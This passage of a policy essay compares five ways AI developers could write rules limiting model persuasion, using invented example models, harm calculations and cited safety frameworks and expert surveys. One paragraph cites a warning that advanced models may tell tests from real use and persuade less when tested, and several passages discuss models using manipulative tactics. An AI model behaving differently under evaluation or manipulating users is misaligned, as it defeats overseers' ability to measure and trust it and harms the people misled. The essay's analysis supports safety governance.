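People agree that a tumour is bad, but their views on basic income affect whether they think it is bad for a voter to become more supportive of one. A regulator who counted shifts of opinion as harm would therefore be taking sides. Counting only manipulation avoids some of this problem, although people also disagree about where manipulation begins.

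Regulators of persuasion must respect free speech, a legal constraint that regulators of benzene never faced. Bernardi and colleagues note that governments can deter election interference by criminalizing it, but only within the requirements of free speech. A legal cap on persuasiveness would be hard to reconcile with those requirements, because sound arguments also persuade people. A developer that limits its own model faces fewer legal obstacles, though its users may object.

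The most important difference may be where the benefits come from. A nuclear plant produces electricity, and the workers' radiation dose is an unwanted by-product, so a thicker shield can reduce the dose without reducing the electricity supply. When a chatbot talks someone out of a conspiracy theory, the benefit comes from the persuasion itself. The closest equivalent is radiotherapy, in which doctors deliberately give a tumour a large dose and try to spare the tissue around it. For that reason, radiation protection exempts patients from its dose limits.

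## Five ways to write a rule for persuasion, compared

Radiation and chemical regulators have tried several kinds of rule for harms with no known safe dose, and AI developers could adapt most of them to persuasion. They could set one threshold or several tiers, accept a standing duty to reduce harm, or limit the total harm they expect to cause. They could also leave persuasion out of their safety frameworks and rely on other measures, as OpenAI did when it revised its Preparedness Framework.

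### Two models and three audiences

Suppose model A moves the average person's opinion by 8 points in one political conversation, and 10 million people have that conversation in a year. Model B moves people by 13 points but reaches only 100,000. A's total is 80 million person-points and B's is 1.3 million, so A changes about 60 times as much opinion, even though B is more persuasive per conversation.

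To compare the harm, we also need a figure for the damage each point does. If the average is 10 cents, which is a guess that no study supports, A does $8 million of harm a year and B does $130,000.

The order reverses if B's only users are 20 senior officials. Between them, they make ten decisions a year in which a mistake would cost the public $1 billion, and they normally get 1% of these wrong. If B misleads them often enough to raise that to 3%, the expected damage is:

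10 decisions × 2% × $1 billion = $200 million

| | Model A | Model B, general public | Model B, officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect per conversation (points) | 8 | 13 | 13 |
| People reached | 10 million | 100,000 | 20 |
| Total opinion change (person-points) | 80 million | 1.3 million | 260 |
| Expected harm per year | $8 million | $130,000 | $200 million |

B now does 25 times as much harm as A, and would still do more harm than A even if the average mistake cost only $41 million. Total opinion change is a useless measure for this audience because it counts a minister's opinion the same as anyone else's.

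### One threshold with a safety margin

Under the simplest rule, a developer must add strong safeguards to any model that scores 12 points or more. This applies to B, whoever its users are, but not to A. The closest precedent is the acceptable daily intake for food additives, a single number with a margin for what the tests might have missed.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) includes persuasion and manipulation among eight categories of risk, and recommends a safety margin for errors in estimating risk. Persuasion tests can miss part of a model's ability. In one experiment, a single instruction cut GPT-5's effect almost in half. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that the most advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a model might also persuade less in tests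 than it could. If a test result could be 3 points too low, the developer should act at 9 points instead of 12.

A single threshold has the advantage that developers can measure the score before release and outsiders can repeat the test. A company that has published a number will also find it harder to abandon the threshold when a profitable model exceeds it. The rule suits the case of B's officials particularly well, because the harm there depends on how well B persuades and hardly at all on how many people it reaches.

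But the margin protects people less than it does in toxicology. Acting at 9 points would keep everyone safe if persuasion were harmless below 12. If persuasion has no safe level, the margin only corrects for errors in the test, and A still does $8 million of harm at 8 points. Lowering the threshold to 8 would make the rule apply to A, but also to many chatbots that hardly anyone uses, since the average conversation in the *Science* experiments moved people by 9.4 points.

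A defender of the threshold can fairly leave mass exposure to other rules, but only if those rules exist. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), a review led from the University of Oxford, finds that developers mostly use capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk and often neglect the context in which people use a model. This makes safeguards harder to justify or adjust, because nothing connects them to a specific harm. The 12-point threshold has the same weakness, since a developer can't explain why 12 is better than 11 without saying what harm it expects at 12.

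### Several tiers with graded duties

A developer could instead take on more duties as a model becomes more persuasive or reaches more people. The numbers below are invented.

| Tier | Score that triggers it | Total that also triggers it (person-points) | Added duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 points | None | Publish the score and the number of political conversations |
| 2 | 6 points | 10 million | Let independent auditors test for political slant |
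| 3 | 9 points | 50 million | Shorten and slow down replies on political subjects |
| 4 | 12 points | None | Write a safety case before release |

A's score puts it in tier 2, but its total moves it up to tier 3. B is in tier 4 with either audience. The totals have to apply after release, because nobody knows beforehand how many people will talk to a model. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports a public consultation in which 14 of 45 participants suggested thresholds based on how a company deploys a system and the number of users it reaches.

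The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed tiers of this kind in 2026 to replace ALARA. Their main advantage is that mistakes have smaller consequences. With a single threshold, a one-point error in a test could determine whether a developer has no duties or must produce a full safety case, whereas with tiers it would usually move the model by one tier at most. The lower tiers also require little work, and they produce the information developers need to set the upper ones. Similarly, the benzene rule required employers to start measuring exposure at half the legal limit.

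Under tiers, though, a developer could raise a model's score from 6.1 to 8.9 without taking on any new duty, as long as the total stayed low enough. Developers would also have a reason to aim for scores just below each threshold, perhaps by making a model less persuasive only on the subjects that testers use. Tiers also go out of date. Most models that Shanghai AI Laboratory tested in 2025 were already in its middle zone for persuasion, and the models that beat the debaters averaged about 13 points, enough for tier 4.

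More tiers would narrow the gaps, and regular revision would keep the tiers useful. But revision would defeat their purpose if a company raised every threshold whenever its models improved, because the duties would then never become stricter, however persuasive the models got.

### A standing duty to reduce manipulation

ALARA suggests a rule that would apply at every capability level. Developers would have to keep looking for ways to make their models less manipulative and adopt any whose cost was reasonable. A fixed cap would also limit how manipulative any model could be, like the dose limits for radiation. The duty to keep making reductions would cover only manipulation, because reducing all persuasion would also make chatbots worse at talking people out of conspiracy theories.

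Suppose A and B both use manipulative tactics in 8% of their replies, close to the rate Akbulut and colleagues found without any instruction to manipulate. Further training would cost $200,000 and halve that rate. Each user receives ten replies a year.

| | Model A | Model B, general public | Model B, officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies per year | 100 million | 1 million | 200 |
| Manipulative replies avoided | 4 million | 40,000 | 8 |
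| Cost of avoiding one | $0.05 | $5 | $25,000 |

If a regulator set the price at $1 for each manipulative reply avoided, only A's developer would have to pay for the training. The duty therefore takes exposure into account without anyone having to decide where harm begins.

At a uniform price, the eight replies to officials count for almost nothing, although one of them could cause a billion-dollar mistake. A cap of 5% for any model that advises senior officials could correct this by requiring B's developer to buy the training. Officials would need stricter protection than the public because their mistakes harm other people, whereas radiation rules are looser for workers than for the public.

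Less manipulation might not mean less harm. In the policy conversations that Akbulut and colleagues studied, far more manipulation made no significant difference to outcomes, so halving the share might leave most of A's $8 million of harm in place. Someone who thinks manipulation is wrong in itself would still consider the money well spent, but someone worried mainly about elections might not.

The price is also a problem. Ziosi and colleagues point out that cost–benefit analysis is poorly suited to highly uncertain safety decisions and to harms that are hard to quantify, and manipulation involves both. Still, even a rough published price would avoid the vagueness that the NRC complained of in ALARA and give critics a specific number to dispute.

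### A budget for expected harm

A risk threshold limits the harm itself. American aviation regulators, for example, say failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable and companies have an incentive to make them too low.

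A developer could treat the limit as a budget. *CENTRY* (2026) defines AI risk as expected harm and proposes a limit for each part of a system, such as its data, hardware and models. For persuasion, the budget would also have to cover the audience, because the audience accounts for most of the difference between A and B.

With a budget of $5 million a year for each model, A is over the limit and B is well within it, unless B advises the officials. Only this rule, of the five, matches the order of harm in the example, but that result depends on assumed harm figures. If a person-point does 1 cent of damage instead of 10, A does only $800,000 of harm and passes easily, so A's developer would have a reason to prefer the lower figure.

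For now, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. For mass persuasion, the calculation would be:

highest permitted effect = budget ÷ (harm per person-point × people reached)

A's limit is $5 million ÷ ($0.10 × 10 million), or 5 points. With a million users, it would be 50 points. With B's 100,000, it would be 500, which exceeds the scale, so B would have no effective limit. The budget becomes a capability threshold that gets stricter as the audience grows. B's effect on the officials needs a separate calculation. If their errors rise in proportion to B's persuasive effect, B's limit is about a third of a point, so in practice B shouldn't advise on those decisions unless something else prevents mistakes.

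Koessler and colleagues also want companies to state increases in risk in absolute terms. They note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Similarly, a 10% increase in persuasive effect would add 8 million person-points for A but only 130,000 for B.

Better estimates would make the budget more useful. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a harmful scenario into steps and first estimates each step without language models, using historical rates, case studies and expert review. Assessors can then estimate how much AI adds to each estimate. For elections, they could use past margins and the measured effects of adverts, but they have no historical record of how much harm a one-point shift in opinion does.

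A developer who doesn't know that figure can still use robust decision making, a method from climate and disaster planning that Ziosi and colleagues describe. It tests each option against many plausible futures instead of one best guess. In the example, A exceeds the budget only if a person-point does more than 6.25 cents of damage. B's work with the officials exceeds it if the average mistake costs more than $25 million, a fortieth of the assumed figure. The case for restricting B there is therefore fairly secure, but the case against A depends on the damage per person-point, which nobody knows.

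### No capability category

Finally, a developer can leave persuasion out of its capability thresholds and instead ban certain uses, watch for covert campaigns and support public measures such as independent audits. OpenAI's current approach is the closest precedent in AI. In chemical regulation, the closest is probably saccharin, which Congress kept on the market with a warning label.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* gives reasons for limiting safety frameworks to a few extreme risks. Its criteria resemble OpenAI's. One is that the harm could be instantaneous or irreversible, and A's influence on 10 million people would probably not meet this criterion. The Forum adds that countries generally recognise the risks that frameworks now cover, but that views of other AI risks may depend on culture. A company that limited political persuasion would have to decide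 which persuasion is harmful, even though countries disagree about that.

Under this approach, the developers can release A and B on the same terms. Usage rules would stop a campaign from running fake accounts with either model, but no one breaks a rule when 10 million people ask A about politics. Public measures can better protect the officials. Requiring two people to approve each important government decision protects against B and any model whose persuasiveness the tests underestimated.

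Raman and colleagues object to focusing on misuse of advanced capabilities because this leaves out slower damage, such as the decline of democratic norms. Their first draft covered only intolerable risks from malicious use. Workshops and new policy proposals led them to widen it, because they came to believe that the most likely insidious harm would come from the cumulative effect of AI systems in important areas of life.

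A supporter of this approach could answer by adding a commitment to review it. Every six months, the developer might publish its models' persuasion scores and how many political conversations they have, and reconsider its policy whenever the total doubles. This would be sensible, but it would bring back a trigger level.

| Rule | Model A | Model B, general public | Model B, officials |
|---|---|---|---|
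| Threshold at 12 points | No action | Strong safeguards | Strong safeguards |
| Tiers | Tier 3 | Tier 4 | Tier 4 |
| Duty to reduce manipulation | Must buy the training | Need not buy it | Must buy it if the 5% cap applies |
| Budget of $5 million | Over | Within | Over |
| No capability category | Usage rules and monitoring | Usage rules and monitoring | The same, plus a second approver |

The threshold and the tiers both require heavy safeguards for B when it talks to the public, even though the harm there is $130,000. Some of this excess comes from acting early, when a developer can't be sure who will use a model. The officials might become customers a year after release. The budget avoids the excess, but only if the developer tracks the audience and reacts quickly when it changes.

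### How small increases add up

A developer that asks how much harm a new model adds must also choose what to compare it with. Suppose a new model may be at most 1 point more persuasive than the best public model. The best public model scores 5, and each release adds half a point.

| Release | Effect (points) | Increase over the previous release | Increase over the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
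| 1 | 5.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 16 | 13 | 0.5 | 8 |

The sixth release is as persuasive as A and the sixteenth is as persuasive as B. Every release passes, and the rule never requires anyone to ask whether 13 points is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Alaga and Chen (2025) warn that each model may look safe compared with the previous one while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. They found that developers did not consistently specify whether their baseline included existing AI models.

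At least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred in some way to comparison with rivals, according to Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. The usual justification is that a model adds little risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and available. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* therefore recommends lighter checks for releases well below the frontier, though it cautions that a comparison at release doesn't establish how much harm may follow.

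Like Google's allowance for rivals' models, this justification fails if a new model leads to more conversations. Williams and colleagues similarly argue that bad health advice is likely to do more harm as more people are exposed to it.

They also compare the problem to a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mining company could say that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at its mine. Courts in some places would still hold all five liable. When harm accumulates slowly, every contributor can be right that its own contribution made no difference.

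### A fixed baseline

One remedy is to compare every release with the same starting point. If the limit is 3 points above the original model, the sixth release passes and the seventh, at 8.5, fails. Anthropic's framework used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessment of risk, before safeguards. Google compares harm with a world without generative AI.

A fixed baseline also makes the increase much easier to measure. A developer that needs 39,200 people per group to detect a difference of half a point needs only 800 to detect the 3.5 points between the original model and the seventh release. A developer that tests each model only against the last one may therefore never find a significant increase, even when the total increase would be easy to detect.

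The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed standard could hold back careful developers while others continue with weaker safeguards, and that the dangers in the world change for reasons unrelated to AI. Persuasion adds a practical difficulty because how easily people are persuaded also changes. If voters learn to distrust chatbots, a model that moved them by 5 points in 2023 might move them by only 3 a few years later, so the developer would have to keep the old model running and test it alongside the new one.

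Another approach, used by European transport regulators, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. This prevents gradual increases in danger because it allows no increase at all. For persuasion, it could mean freezing models' persuasive ability at today's level, even for helpful uses, or requiring better safeguards to offset each increase in ability.

It is also unclear whose models belong in the baseline. Koessler and colleagues note that it could include a company's own current systems or only its competitors'. If companies also count the models they expect rivals to release, each might behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

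Even a good baseline for persuasive effect doesn't measure exposure. Ten companies could all stay within 3 points of the 2023 level while the number of political conversations grew a hundredfold. To apply an equivalent of the radiation limit on each person's total dose, someone would have to add up conversations across companies. Ziosi and colleagues list measuring risk that builds up across the industry as an open problem. They classify it as a shortcoming in how organisations apply existing ideas rather than a lack of scientific agreement.

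### What experts prefer

Schuett and colleagues invited 379 people from government, business, universities and civil society to take their survey in autumn 2024, and 166 took part. Respondents rated statements about AI thresholds in general from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
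| Risk thresholds should inform decisions about release | 1.22 |
| There should be several tiers of capability thresholds | 0.90 |
| Between acceptable and unacceptable risk, companies should reduce risk unless the cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

These answers support combining tiers, risk estimates and a duty to keep reducing risk. Respondents were neutral on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block a release, mainly because they considered risk estimates unreliable. Koessler and colleagues give similar advice, although the two papers share an author.

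The survey is much weaker evidence about whether to have a threshold for persuasion at all. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether thresholds are the right tool, or for which risks, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. A participant who preferred usage rules had no obvious way to say so in the ratings, though some participants questioned thresholds in their comments.

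Respondents from the private sector were, on average, neutral about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while everyone else mildly supported it (0.70). They also supported telling an independent public body when a model exceeds a capability threshold less than others did (0.50 against 1.33). Companies may know more about the practical difficulties, but they also have more to lose from both requirements.

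### Who chooses the assumptions

Someone has to choose how much weight to give each point of opinion change, which model serves as the baseline, and how hard testers must try to make a model persuasive. The first choice alone can determine whether A exceeds its budget.

Miranda Bogen argues in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* that such choices decide the outcome without anyone having to make an openly political claim. She expects AI companies to dominate these choices, because they know their systems best and hold much of the evidence. She compares them to DuPont. Its toxicologists noticed around 1961 that PFAS seemed to enlarge rats' livers, and she says the company suppressed the evidence. For persuasion, the most important private information is probably exposure, because outside researchers can measure how well a chatbot persuades people, but only its developer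 knows how many political conversations it has.

Bogen wants AI policy to separate estimating harm from deciding how much harm is acceptable, as the National Research Council's Red Book recommended for chemicals. Safety frameworks usually leave both to the developer. Under her proposal, companies and governments would have to state openly how much risk they were willing to impose, and the public could challenge them. She doesn't expect better measurement to settle these disputes, and thinks the disagreement over what counts as evidence may last for decades.

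She also warns experts not to dismiss public anger, quoting the risk communication expert Peter Sandman, who defines risk as hazard (the danger that experts calculate) plus outrage. For example, the hidden arguments in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues barely moved people's opinions. A budget for expected harm might therefore treat a company that used such arguments on its customers as a minor case, but many of those customers would be furious. Bogen adds that outrage with no basis in reality can draw attention away from better-documented harms, so it can't replace measurement either.

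She admits the comparison with environmental regulation is imperfect. The set of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite and the physics of radiation is stable, whereas new AI models keep appearing and a minor adjustment can change a model's safety. A persuasion score may therefore be out of date after the next update. She also acknowledges the conflict with free expression.

Her proposed separation is even harder for persuasion, because deciding whether a given change of opinion counts as harm is already a political judgement. Whoever decides what risk is acceptable would have to supply that part of the estimate.
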